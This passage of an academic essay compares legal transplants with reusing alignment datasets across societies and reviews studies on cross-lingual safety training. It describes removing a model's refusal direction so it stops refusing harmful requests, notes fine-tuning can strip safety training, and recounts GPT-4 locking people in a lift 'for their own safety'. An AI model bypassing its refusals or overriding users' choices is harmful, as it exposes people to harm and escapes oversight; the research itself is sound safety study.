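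The High Court took the same approach in August 2026, when it threw out a claim against Virgin Media by a contractor that built its fibre networks. According to 4 Pump Court's *Another blow to the “relational contract”* (2026), the judge asked whether the contracts had a gap that a duty of good faith was needed to fill, and found that the contractor had not tried to identify one. 4 Pump Court's barristers acted for Virgin Media, but Peters & Peters' *Mind the gap* (2026) similarly reports that the courts keep rejecting these claims without ruling them out.

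Teubner's forecast about style has therefore held up, although the courts relied on the nine features for a time. English judges now focus even more narrowly than he expected, tending to examine the individual contract rather than the type of relationship. But they had worked case by case for centuries, so a lawyer with no theory of coupling could have made the same forecast.

The forecast about content was bolder, and its best support is a dispute at a driving school. In *Ellis & ors v Benson*, Freedman (2025) decided a claim by twenty instructors, formerly the school's franchisees, who accused its managing director of abuse and intimidation. Their contracts described them as independent contractors, but Lewis Silkin's *High Court implies good faith obligations in driving school franchise agreements* (2025) reports that the court found the school in reality had a great deal of control over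 them and they had little bargaining power. The judge found that the director's overbearing behaviour had breached a duty of good faith, even though the instructors had not accused him of dishonesty or the school of failing to provide the services it had promised. *Private government* is a good name for what the court restrained. *Oppressive employment by another route* (2025) notes how closely many franchisees resemble employees.

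DLA Piper's *Good faith in commercial contracts* (2024) explains a separate doctrine, the Braganza duty, which requires a party whose contract gives it a discretion to exercise that discretion in good faith. This limits private power in much the way that Teubner described.

Other successful claims fit his forecast poorly. In 2018 Leggatt found a duty of good faith in a joint venture between two business people, and held that one had breached it by negotiating to sell his shares without telling the other. This duty of loyalty between partners is much closer to the German model. The driving school judgment may also be overturned, because the Court of Appeal has given permission for an appeal. Butler, who represented the school, considers the judgment a significant extension of the law.

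Canada is harder for Teubner to explain. In *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014), its Supreme Court declared good faith an organising principle of contract law and created a duty of honest performance that applies to every contract, whatever the parties intended. Teubner put Canada in the same group of market economies as Britain, and most of Canada shares the English style of legal reasoning, so his theory gives no obvious reason for the two to diverge. He could reply that the Canadian duty mainly forbids deceit and does not require German-style cooperation. Some English scholarship also favours a wider duty. Younesi (2026) argues in *Beyond Relational Contracts* that English law should imply good faith into all commercial agreements.

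It is also doubtful how much of this the directive caused. It covers consumer contracts, whereas these disputes were between businesses. Leggatt mentioned European legislation in *Yam Seng*, so that legislation had some influence, but Canada reached a broader principle without such a directive. The cases show that English lawyers argue about good faith far more than they used to, but not that British companies changed how they do business, which is the other half of what Teubner meant by an irritant.

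### Judging the ties in advance

If lawyers can recognise a tightly coupled rule only after it has failed, then calling it tightly coupled just restates the failure. Some of Kahn-Freund's examples raise this worry. Britain accepted international rules on bills of lading, the documents that cover cargo at sea, but refused the Geneva conventions of 1930 and 1931 on bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay money. Both subjects look mechanical. Kahn-Freund explains that English lawyers were proud of their own code of 1882 and would not give up the principle that nobody can make a forgery valid.

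Divorce law looked organic but moved easily between countries. So did the French system of special courts for complaints against the state, which much of the Continent copied even though it distributes power between judges and officials. In each case Kahn-Freund can identify who helped or blocked the import, but someone who knew only the subject of the rule would often have guessed wrong about whether it would transfer.

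Teubner's version is even harder to refute. He allows that a tightly coupled rule may be rejected outright, may destroy the existing tie between law and society, or may start a long process in which both change. He excludes only the possibility that the rule works as it did at home. If that happened, a defender could always say that the coupling must have been loose.

The solution is to rate a rule's ties before knowing how its transplant turned out. Kahn-Freund's questions about who supports a rule at home and who would oppose it abroad can be answered before anyone imports it. So can the question of which trade associations, churches or professions help write the standards that courts apply. Researchers could give descriptions of past transplants to experts who do not know the results, ask them to rate the ties, and compare the ratings with what happened. Teubner did something similar for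 one rule, describing the two economies and publishing his forecast years before *Yam Seng*. That was a fair test, but a mixed result for one rule cannot show that the method works.

### Predictions for datasets

Unlike Watson's theory or Legrand's, the idea of coupling suggests that some items within a single alignment dataset should carry over better than others. Item A, the request for help with a bomb, should carry over well because people almost everywhere want the model to refuse, and their reasons depend little on local institutions. Item B, about the brother whose parents oppose his marriage, should carry over less well. Whether stressing his own choice is good advice depends on how much say parents usually have, whether the couple will live with them and what their religion expects.

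Kahn-Freund might not have chosen Item B as the difficult case, since he had seen family law transfer so well between countries. His theory suggests that the most trouble would come from items that organised groups fight over, such as questions about strikes or blasphemy. Teubner's theory gives reason to expect trouble with those items too, and also with family advice that no party or church has taken up. An experiment with both kinds of item could distinguish between the two theories.

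Again, people who know the receiving society would first have to rate how far the right response to each item depends on family life, religion, politics or business there. Experimenters would then group the items by rating, train models on the different groups, and ask local users about the models' answers. They should not use disagreement between the two societies' annotators as the rating, because that is too close to the result they are trying to predict. If the items with the strongest local ties carried over as well as the rest, the prediction would be wrong.

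Teubner's irritants suggest a second prediction, that imported data will also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. A model trained on many translated items like B might start to stress personal choice when a user asks about caring for an elderly mother or leaving the family business, even if no item mentioned either subject. With safety data, the side effect might be over-refusal.

To look for such effects, experimenters would have to test the model on subjects the training data did not cover, both before and after training. A change alone would not be enough, because any training can have side effects, including training on data that local people wrote. The experimenters would also need a second model trained on the same amount of this native data. The result would favour Teubner only if the imported data disturbed the model's other behaviour more than the native data did.

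## Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard on how a rule is received

Kahn-Freund and Teubner judged a rule's chances of working abroad by what it depended on in its original country. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, looked at the receiving country. They argue that imported law works well if the country adapted it to local conditions or if people there already knew its basic principles, and that these factors matter more than where the law came from.

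The economists Berkowitz and Richard and the legal scholar Pistor were responding to Rafael La Porta and three other economists, who had sorted countries into four legal families: English common law, and French, German and Scandinavian civil law. La Porta's group found that statutes in the English family protect investors best, and some readers concluded that poor countries should import English-style law. But Russia had imported the most sophisticated company law in its region, and shareholders there still could not rely on their rights.

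### From understanding to better courts

Berkowitz and colleagues start from the idea that a law works only if people understand it. Even "do not steal" is unclear until someone decides whether it covers grazing too many animals on shared land, or taking something and meaning to return it. People in the source society decide such cases using values they share, and most of them know the basic ideas of their law without having read it. Berkowitz and colleagues think only some countries can give an imported rule a workable meaning, whereas Legrand concluded from similar observations that no rule can move between societies.

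People use a law if they understand it and it suits their affairs. They then want good courts and have a reason to pay for them. Judges and lawyers do better work with rules that fit what they already know, and they improve the law as new problems arise. People avoid a law that makes little sense to them, and courts may apply it in ways its drafters never intended. People then trust and use the courts less. In early twentieth-century China, many businesses called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family firms. They raised most of their money through relatives, who also made sure that debtors paid, so a law designed for outside investors was of little use to them.

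Berkowitz and colleagues call the resulting weakness the transplant effect. They call a country a "receptive transplant" if it escaped this effect, either by adapting the law or because its people were already familiar with the law. Adaptation does not require large changes, but lawmakers must at least have made an informed choice between alternatives. Familiarity requires a shared legal history recent enough to show in everyday practice, so shared roots in ancient Roman law do not count.

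### Japan and Colombia

Japan reorganised its courts in the 1870s, and their decisions gradually introduced elements of Western law before the country had comprehensive codes. Foreign governments had pressed Japan to reform, but Japanese lawmakers chose what to adopt. The drafters began with French models, then based the final civil code mainly on German law. They compared foreign systems extensively and left room for local custom. John Henry Wigmore, a Western observer of the reforms, concluded that "the Codes are not in conflict with existing custom".

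Colombia also chose its law freely, but it copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. One of the few changes its lawmakers made was to drop the requirement, which most of Europe had at the time, that the state approve every new corporation. At the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed this requirement, Colombia revised its code on a Chilean model and made approval compulsory. The legislative records contain no reason for either decision. The country had few trained lawyers, and Berkowitz and colleagues infer that lawmakers adopted the texts without considering their contents.

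Colombia did alter the code, so counting amendments is not enough to measure adaptation. Graziadei observes that some local changes make imported law work better, while others reflect resistance or accidents of history.

Capable officials might also explain the contrast. A government that can spend decades comparing foreign codes probably has such officials, and they might have built good courts with almost any code. With only two countries to compare, it is impossible to tell whether Japan's careful comparison of codes or the ability of its officials made the difference.

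### Forty-nine countries

The statistical study uses the same 49 countries as La Porta's. Berkowitz and colleagues classify ten as origin countries, which developed their law mostly on their own: Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland and four Nordic countries. The other 39 imported theirs, mainly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Eleven of them count as receptive. Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan qualify through adaptation; Australia, Belgium, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand qualify through familiarity; and Italy and the Netherlands qualify through both. The remaining 28 are classified as unreceptive.

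Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard combine five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995 into an index of how well legal institutions work, which they call legality. The ratings cover the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break its contracts. Scores run from 8.51 to 21.91, with a standard deviation of 4.32.

They then estimate how legality varies with the manner of reception, the legal family and membership of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They remove, one at a time, the variables that make no statistically clear difference. What remains is

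legality = 16.731 − 3.017U − 2.060F + 4.271M,

where U is 1 for an unreceptive transplant, F is 1 for a country in the French family, M is 1 for an OECD member, and each is otherwise 0. An unreceptive transplant therefore scores 3.017 points lower than a similar country, or about 70% of a standard deviation. French origin costs 2.060 points, about 48% of one. Receptive transplants are statistically indistinguishable from origin countries, although with only 11 countries in one group and ten in the other, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

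The formula gives Japan, a receptive OECD member in the German family, a legality score of 21.00. Colombia, which was unreceptive, French in origin and outside the OECD, gets 11.65. The manner of reception accounts for about a third of the 9.35-point gap, and OECD membership for nearly half.

In a second equation, each extra point of legality goes with a rise of 0.329 in the natural logarithm of income per head. An unreceptive transplant therefore changes log income by 0.329 × −3.017, or about −0.99, which means a country would have roughly 37% of the income otherwise expected (e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37). Berkowitz and colleagues calculate that if Colombia had been receptive, its income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400. They find no effect on income except through legality, so they warn reformers not to expect quick gains.

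The 37% is a rough estimate. The 3.017 has a standard error of 0.958, so the data are compatible with a loss of about 1.1 to 4.9 points. Even if the 0.329 were exact, losses in that range would correspond to incomes from about 69% down to 20% of the expected level.

The evidence that reception matters more than the source is also weaker than the evidence that it matters at all. The two estimated losses, 3.017 and 2.060, differ by about one standard error, and Berkowitz and colleagues call the effect of unreceptive reception only marginally worse. The evidence is stronger in a different set of ratings from 1997 and 1998, where the estimated loss is 87% of a standard deviation for unreceptive reception and 35% for French origin.

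### Similar statutes, different courts

Berkowitz and colleagues checked whether unreceptive countries had poor results simply because they had imported worse rules. If so, no theory of reception would be needed to explain those results. To check, they used La Porta's scores, which are higher where statutes give shareholders and creditors stronger protection.

| Group | Shareholder rights | Creditor rights |
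|---|---|---|
| Origin countries | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Receptive transplants | 3.27 | 1.91 |
| Unreceptive transplants | 2.89 | 2.58 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the unreceptive countries score highest on creditor rights. Someone reading only the statutes could not have told which countries had effective courts.

The scores are doubtful. Siems (2007), in *Shareholder Protection Around the World (“Leximetric II”)*, reports that several studies have found many coding errors in La Porta's shareholder index, and argues that it leaves out the most significant parts of the law. His own index covers ten rules in 20 countries from 1995 to 2005. Japan, France, Canada, Britain and the United States had the highest scores in both 1995 and 2005, and Berkowitz and colleagues class all five as origin countries or receptive transplants. So the statutes may have differed more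 than the table suggests.

Siems nevertheless found the same gap between written law and practice. In 2005 China scored surprisingly well for shareholder protection and Switzerland poorly, although Switzerland was far ahead on the rule of law. Pakistan and Mexico improved their shareholder law over the decade while their ratings for the rule of law fell. Siems thinks this is probably because copying rules is easier than repairing inefficient courts.

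He also thinks the distinction between origin and transplant countries needs more detail. In his account, it matters which version of a law a country copied, whether it kept up with later changes in the source country, and whether it eventually went its own way. In *Evolution of Corporate Law and the Transplant Effect*, Pistor, Keinan and colleagues (2003) studied such changes in six countries and found that imported law, whatever its legal family, often goes unchanged for long periods and then changes radically or even erratically. We would expect this if few people use the law and press for gradual improvements, and Colombia's reversals on corporations fit the pattern. But Pistor helped to develop the original theory, and six countries are a small sample.

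### Who decides what counts as receptive

The study depends on labels that Berkowitz and colleagues assigned by hand, and some are debatable. Uruguay took most of its law from neighbouring Argentina, with which it shared a Spanish legal past, yet they code it as unfamiliar with the law it imported. In Hong Kong, an 1844 ordinance applied English law except where local circumstances made it inappropriate. This looks at least a little like adaptation, but they code Hong Kong as unreceptive too.

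The study also classes Turkey as an unreceptive transplant. That label fits the imported marriage rules much better than the contract rules, and it fits the Turkish public better than the lawyers who chose the Swiss codes. A single label for a whole country hides these differences, and it also leaves out later imports. West (2001) points out in *The Puzzling Divergence of Corporate Law* that Japan based its modern Commercial Code of 1950 on an Illinois statute, whereas the study treats Japan as a German-family country.

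The coders also knew how each country had turned out. Deciding whether nineteenth-century lawmakers made an "informed choice" takes judgment, and a coder can more easily see wisdom in the choices of a country that later prospered. Berkowitz and colleagues recoded Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive, and in a separate check counted Finland, Norway and the United States as receptive transplants instead of origin countries. The results barely changed. This shows that the finding does not depend on how those six countries were coded, but to rule out hindsight, someone who didn't know the outcomes would have to recode all 39 importers.

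The regressions never separate adaptation from familiarity, since a country with either counts as receptive. Only four countries qualify through adaptation alone, so the study offers little evidence that a society can make up for unfamiliarity by adapting the law. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants advice, because familiarity depends on a country's past and adaptation is the only one of the two it can choose.

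### Wealth and empire

Legality and income per head have a correlation of 0.906. Good courts may raise incomes, but rich countries can also afford better courts, and the people who rate legality may judge a country's institutions more favorably if they know it is rich.

Controlling for OECD membership does not solve this. Of the 21 origin countries and receptive transplants, 18 belonged to the OECD at the start of 1994, compared with four of the 28 unreceptive transplants. Because membership and receptivity overlap so much, the estimate depends heavily on a few unusual countries such as Chile and Greece. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that being an unreceptive transplant may itself have kept countries out of the OECD. If so, the control hides part of the effect, and the full difference would be 3.017 + 4.271, or about 7.3 points. They regard this as the most relevant comparison. But if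 rich countries joined the OECD for other reasons, the larger figure includes advantages that the manner of reception did not create.

Colonial history is a harder problem, because the countries counted as familiar with English law include Australia, Canada and New Zealand, where English-speaking settlers brought the law with them and took power from the indigenous peoples by force. The law hardly moved from one society to another, since it continued to govern people who had grown up with it. The settlers also brought money, schooling and trade connections, any of which could have led to better institutions.

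Empires also did not distribute their law at random. According to Burset (2020), people at the time expected English law to turn a colony into a commercial society, and officials preserved local law where they wanted to keep their subjects poor, so the choice of law was also a choice about the colony's economy. Chang, Chilton and colleagues (2024), in *Colonial Experiences and Contemporary Laws*, found that countries with a shared colonial past have more similar laws today, and that this effect is about twice as large as the effect of shared legal origins. They compared the content of laws, not the quality of courts, but the finding suggests that legal family is a poor measure of what empires left behind.

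Graziadei complains about the quality of the economic indicators in this kind of research, but still thinks that a law's chances of success depend more on how a country adopts it than on the nature of the law. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence. The study makes a plausible case that unreceptive countries ended up with weaker institutions, but it cannot show how much of the weakness came from the law.

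### Adaptation and familiarity in a dataset

For alignment data, the theory implies that local adaptation and prior familiarity will matter more than the quality or size of the source dataset. The study's nearest equivalent to dataset quality is the legal family. The study has no equivalent to dataset size, so the prediction about size is more speculative.

Teubner's theory gave reason to expect trouble with Item B, about the brother whose parents oppose his marriage, but Berkowitz and colleagues give more reason for hope. If local people who know how families there settle such disputes rewrote the item, it could train a model to give useful advice. Without that rewriting, a larger or more carefully checked collection of foreign family advice would help much less.

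Developers could measure adaptation by asking local reviewers to record whether they kept, changed or dropped each item, and why. The score would be the share of items for which reviewers had considered an alternative. Changes made without local knowledge would not count, but items deliberately left alone would, as the study counts an informed decision to keep a foreign rule. Other local people could then compare the original and changed versions, without being told which was which, and judge whether the changes were improvements.

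Trials of adapted data should include a Colombian condition, in which people who do not know the receiving society rewrite the same number of items just as heavily. If models trained on those items do as well as models trained on properly adapted ones, the benefit comes from rewriting in general, not from adaptation.

Familiarity is harder to define, because the legal study concerned people's familiarity, whereas here it could be the users' or the model's. Experimenters could measure the model's familiarity before any training on the imported data. They would show it pairs of answers like those in Item B, ask which one most people in the receiving society would choose, and compare its predictions with local people's actual choices. They should test its command of the language separately, since a model that writes excellent French may still answer questions about families in Senegal poorly.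 Another possible measure is how far the model uses shared representations, meaning similar internal patterns for the same request in two languages.

Familiarity could mislead experimenters much as wealth may have misled the economists. A model usually has the most information about societies that have produced a lot of text, and it may perform better in their languages for many other reasons. But experimenters can assign familiarity at random, which nobody could do with Colombia. They could train one copy of a model on extra text about the receiving society and another copy on the same amount of unrelated text in the same language, then train both on the same imported dataset.

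They could test adaptation against the source dataset in a similar way, by spending the same amount on adapting the items as on buying more or better ones from the source society. If local people preferred the answers of the model trained on the extra or better source items, that would be evidence against the prediction.

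## Whether a dataset is enough like a law

Every prediction so far depends on alignment datasets being enough like laws, a comparison that Watson, Legrand and the others never made. If datasets lack whatever made legal transplants succeed or fail, we can learn little about training data from the history of Turkey or Colombia.

### The case for the comparison

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judging cases and aligning a model have the same structure. A judge starts from general rules, looks at how earlier courts applied them, and extends the pattern to the new case. A language model extends patterns from its training data, and developers steer it with principles and examples. Caputo likens the huge body of text on which a model first trains to a judge's general background, and the smaller alignment data that follow to the precedents that bear most directly on the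 case.

Judges and models need both rules and cases. A rule against vehicles in the park, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example, means little until someone gives instances of a vehicle. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways, so the reader also needs some idea of which similarities matter. For example, a model could learn from Item B, about the brother whose parents oppose his marriage, to favour personal choice in marriage, to favour it in every family quarrel, or just to avoid preaching.

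*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) draws a closer parallel between law and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles. Writing the principles corresponds to legislation. A model then decides which of two answers better follows a principle, as a court would, and training on those decisions corresponds to enforcement. The results depend heavily on the interpreter. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under the novelist Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. When a couple wanted to go down to the lobby during an epidemic lockdown, it locked them in for their own safety. Later, under the same laws, it let them out because keeping them there could do more harm than good.

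On this view, a preference dataset resembles a collection of decided cases more than a code. Research on legal transplants covers cases too. *Malicious Legal Transplants* notes that scholars now discuss courts' citations of foreign judgments as well as copied statutes. But judgments usually give reasons and most dataset items don't, so an imported item offers less guidance on when to apply it. This makes the unintended side effects Teubner describes somewhat more likely.

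In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey three uses of law in alignment: training AI systems to obey it, borrowing its methods of interpretation, and copying its arrangements for trust, such as an agent's duties to a client. They also ask which country's law a system should follow, and suggest that this could depend on the location of the servers, the developer, the user or the people affected. Choosing which law applies is different from transplanting a law, since an English court can apply Swiss law to a Swiss contract without England adopting the Swiss rule.

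Neither work considers what happens to a rule when another society adopts it. Caputo deals only with precedent in common-law countries, but asks for examples from varied cultural backgrounds, noting that some people think piety requires covering the head in prayer and others think it requires uncovering it. Caputo also quotes the researchers behind Constitutional AI, who warn that a model's idea of what is good for humanity "will necessarily be culture-bound". The two works make a good case that data guide a model somewhat as precedents guide a judge. Whether datasets move between societies as laws do is a separate question, and the answer depends on how datasets and laws differ.

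### Who does the interpreting

Judges who stretch a rule usually know they are doing it. Turkish courts, for example, knew that the country had no proper land register, and improvised. Training involves no such decision and makes the preferred answers more probable whether or not they suit the people who will use the model. Kolt and colleagues note that some systems can consult written specifications before they answer, which brings them closer to judges, but by then the preference data have already shaped the model.

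The French code succeeded abroad partly because local lawyers could adapt its looser provisions. Nobody adapts a dataset item once training is over, which weakens the prediction drawn from Watson's work that imported data will mostly work.

It also weakens Legrand's prediction. He thinks a rule changes because people with a different upbringing read it, but if one model trains on both the English and Turkish versions of Item B, the reader is the same. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models' responses to statements taken from debates. The models reflected the values of the countries that developed them, and changing the language of the prompt generally made no statistically significant difference. A translated item might therefore keep its original meaning, which is the opposite of what Legrand describes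 but would be no better for a Turkish user. This evidence is indirect, because the study examined finished models and scored their values with machine-generated labels.

He and colleagues tried to supply some of the discipline that courts have. They rewrote ambiguous principles and, separately, told models how to interpret them. Both measures made a panel of interpreters agree significantly more often when tested on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. But agreement is not enough for a receiving society, because the interpreters could all settle on an American reading.

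### One model for many societies

Turkey's adoption of the Swiss civil code did not change the law in Switzerland. A multilingual model, however, uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all its languages, so training it on data meant for Turkish users can also change its answers in English.

*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) trained each model on one culture's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and tested it on that culture and others. The adapted models failed to preserve even their own culture's perspective, a problem the paper calls cultural interference. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that training on several cultures' data did not always beat training on one. Its system, CultureManager, includes a mechanism to limit interference and did better than existing methods on most tasks, so the problem may be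 partly fixable.

A model's answers can also become more accurate and less varied at the same time. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that training existing models further on cultural data, known as fine-tuning, brought their answers closer to people's but sharply narrowed their range. On multiple-choice questions where human opinion was broadly spread, the models' answers were concentrated on one or two options. The paper hypothesizes that fine-tuning squeezes many cultures' values into a small part of the model's internal space and pushes minority cultures aside.

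This strengthens Teubner's prediction that imports will have side effects, and extends it to the source society. It also makes the comparison with native data more important, because data about the culture a model is meant to serve can cause interference too. Adapting items for one society might make answers worse in another, which complicates the prediction from Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard. A fair test of that prediction has to include users in both societies. Adaptation could also improve answers in the other society, since shared parameters make cross-lingual transfer possible.

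### A language is not a jurisdiction

A parliament makes laws for one territory, but a Spanish dataset may be used to train models for people in Madrid, Bogotá and much of Los Angeles. People who share a language can also differ in culture within one city, since a Turkish family in Berlin may ask its questions in German. For Item B, a user's country or religion may matter far more than the language of the question.

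*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with survey data on public opinion. Google's Gemma models matched opinion better in the languages they handled better, but OpenAI's models did not. The consistency of a model's answers predicted how well they matched opinion better than its command of the language did.

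Prompting a model in the local language sometimes helps it match local people's answers. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) describes a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat came closer to Egyptians' survey answers when prompted in Arabic. However, a third model, mT0-XXL, matched Americans' answers better in Arabic than in English.

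Mentioning a culture can greatly change a model's behaviour. *CuBEs* (2026) tested models with twelve cultural framings and a baseline, and scored the strength of various behaviours on a ten-point scale. The most reactive models shifted by more than four points on average. For nine model-behaviour pairs, at least one framing produced the opposite result from the baseline. But a shift shows only that the model reacts to the framing, and the shift may well be towards a stereotype.

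The mismatch between languages and societies causes the most trouble for the theories of Kahn-Freund and of Berkowitz and colleagues, because they depend on facts about a particular country, such as the role of its churches and unions or its familiarity with a law. Arabic speakers live in many countries, which differ in these respects. Researchers can get round this by rating items separately for each society.

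The mismatch is useful for testing Legrand's argument because it separates a change of society from a change of language. American items can be used in Ireland or Nigeria without translation. If people there judged the same model's English answers differently than Americans did, translation could not explain the difference.

### What the model has already read

The drafters of the Swiss code did not have Turkish villages in mind, and few villagers can have read the code. Before alignment training, a large model has usually been trained on a good deal of text from both the society where the dataset was made and the one where it is reused, although on far less text in Hausa than in French. This makes Berkowitz and colleagues' prediction about familiarity more likely to hold. Caputo describes fine-tuning as pointing a model to part of what it has already learned. If that is right, a few well-adapted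 items might bring out a lot of local knowledge.

But a model can know a society's views without expressing them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's preferences take firm shape during fine-tuning. It also describes an evaluation of five GPT models, whose values stayed close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries no matter which culture the prompt specified. That result fits poorly with the large shifts in *CuBEs*, though *CuBEs* measured behaviours instead of survey values.

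If fine-tuning has so much influence, imported items could override a model's familiarity with the receiving society. Experimenters could test this by asking a model, before and after training it on these items, which answer to Item B most local people would prefer and what advice it would give a local user. If its predictions stayed accurate but its advice moved away from them, the items would have overridden its familiarity without erasing it. Familiarity would then be much less protection than the legal theory suggests.

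### No appeal and no repeal

Legislatures can respond when a transplanted law fits badly. Turkey's parliament responded to unregistered marriages with amnesties, and Britain's repealed the Industrial Relations Act within three years. A model's users can complain or switch to another model, but they cannot appeal against an item in the dataset or vote to remove it. A paper by He and colleagues lists the ways American law limits the harm from bad rules and bad readings of them, including appeals, binding precedent, amendment and the courts' power to strike down vague laws. It finds almost nothing comparable in alignment. Kolt and colleagues add that developers typically write the specifications themselves and that many leading reward models are not public. Consultation has been narrow so far. About 1,000 people cast more than 38,000 votes on principles for Anthropic's Collective Constitutional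 AI project, and all of them were American.

Berkowitz and colleagues argue that people who understand a law use it and demand better courts, which then improve the law. A dataset does not start such a process. Adapting it may improve a model's answers straight away, but there is little reason to expect them to keep improving.

Kahn-Freund's prediction that politically contested items will cause trouble also changes for datasets. Unions and churches can lobby a developer or a government, but they have no vote on the dataset, so there will probably be fewer open rejections and more bad answers that nobody corrects. Watson claims that unsuitable rules last because nobody with the power to change them cares enough to do so, which seems even more plausible for data than for law.

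### Experiments and reversals

Developers can test all these predictions by training copies of a model on different data, and can keep the old version in case the new ones are worse. Such tests are most useful for Berkowitz and colleagues' prediction, because wealth and empire made their evidence hard to interpret.

The experiments are useful only if their measurements are sound. Researchers often have another language model judge the answers, and *CuBEs* warns in its subtitle about the limitations of "culture-blind" judges. Local people are a safer choice. Averages can also mislead, since the fine-tuned models in *Aligned but Flattened* would look like a clear success if judged only by how closely they matched the survey.

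Time is a harder limit on experiments. French judges took more than ninety years to find strict liability in Article 1384, and few experiments will run that long. Short experiments can detect the side effects Teubner describes, but not the long process in which a society and an imported rule change each other.

A developer can easily reverse an import only in its own service, because copies that others have downloaded stay as they are. An import can also be lost by accident more easily than a civil code can. Caputo notes that further fine-tuning can strip out a model's safety training fairly easily, even when the people doing it do not intend to.

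### Which predictions remain

The predictions that depended on institutions are weakened most, because an experiment on training data cannot show organised groups forcing a repeal or satisfied users building better courts.

The predictions about a model's answers can still be tested. The prediction about coupling applies best to datasets, because Item B is difficult due to what families expect of one another, which would be true even without courts. Teubner's side effects look more likely with datasets than with laws. Developers can still test whether adaptation and familiarity help if they choose a particular society, not just a language. They can also test Watson's claim that imports mostly work, but there is less reason to believe it for datasets because there are no local lawyers to repair them.

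Legrand's prediction needs a more precise test, because a translated item can fail in two ways. The model may learn something new from it, as he would expect, or it may learn the original lesson, which its users do not want. To tell these apart, experimenters could train a model on the translated Item B and have bilingual people from both societies judge its Turkish answers. If the source society's judges approved and the Turkish judges did not, the item probably kept its meaning but was no longer useful. If the source society's judges no longer recognised the advice as their own, the result would support Legrand's prediction.

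## Whether safety training in one language protects users of another

Hardly anyone disputes that a model should refuse Item A, the request for help with a bomb. So if training a model to refuse in English leaves speakers of Korean or Hausa unprotected, the model probably has not connected those languages with English. Researchers have looked for cross-lingual transfer in what models write and in the internal activity that produces it.

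### Toxic text in seventeen languages

Several studies from 2023 and early 2024 found that models trained mainly in English to refuse malicious requests often complied with them in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) instead tried to stop models from continuing a piece of text abusively. They used DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one, and translated none of the data.

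They then gave the models provocative prompts in 17 languages, generated 25 short continuations of each, and scored them with an automatic classifier. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues adjusted under 2% of their parameters. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, went from 64.2% to 20.1%. The training also made the text somewhat less fluent and, in the larger models, less varied.

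To explain the transfer, the researchers looked at mGPT's neurons. A neuron in a language model responds to some pattern in the text and, when active, makes certain words more likely to come next. Using a toxicity detector trained on English comments, they picked the 100 neurons whose output looked most toxic, and found that 36 of these were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of the 36 made words on one theme, such as sex or political corruption, more likely in several languages. Toxic prompts in many of the other languages activated the same neurons.

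Turning down these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale. English DPO had a similar effect, since the neurons responded much less to toxic prompts in every language after training.

The improvement still varied between languages. To predict it, Li and colleagues took 200 toxic prompts that existed in all the languages and checked how often mGPT's internal representation of, say, a Korean prompt was closest to that of its English counterpart. The more often the two matched, the more English training reduced toxicity in that language. The correlation was 0.73, so matching accounts for roughly half of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Dutch and other Romance and Germanic languages, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

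This is encouraging for the prediction that familiarity helps an imported dataset work, but it concerns only the model's familiarity with a language. Li and colleagues did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity fell. They also left out the languages with the least data because their classifier did not cover them.

### From toxic text to refusals

Refusing a request is a different skill from avoiding abusive language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested refusal in Llama 3.1 models that other developers had altered to remove it. This alteration works on the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction in that space, called the refusal direction. If developers delete the part of the state that lies along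 this direction, the model stops refusing most harmful requests.

The researchers then taught the models to refuse again, using DPO on different mixtures of 12 European languages. Training on 2,889 English examples cut the 70-billion-parameter model's average attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, from 67.9% to 5.1%. The rate fell in every language, but it was still 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. Training on all 12 languages brought the average down to 0.5%.

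The paper concludes that training on English alone is not enough, but the 12-language mixture also contained 12 times as many examples. With the 8-billion-parameter model, English alone did slightly better than the mixture, at 2.5% against 3.5%.

The researchers also trained copies of the smaller model on one language each. English training left a rate of 6.2% in Latvian, better than the 8.1% from Latvian training. Latvian training left a rate of 35% in English. Safety training apparently works best in a language the model knows well, even if the users speak another. Training in one language often helped in related ones, as it did between Polish and Czech, but Portuguese training worked much better for Spanish than for Italian.

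Meta had safety-trained these models before anyone removed their refusals. A few thousand English examples may therefore have restored refusals the models had already learned in the other languages, which is easier than teaching them for the first time.

### Neurons and pathways that languages share

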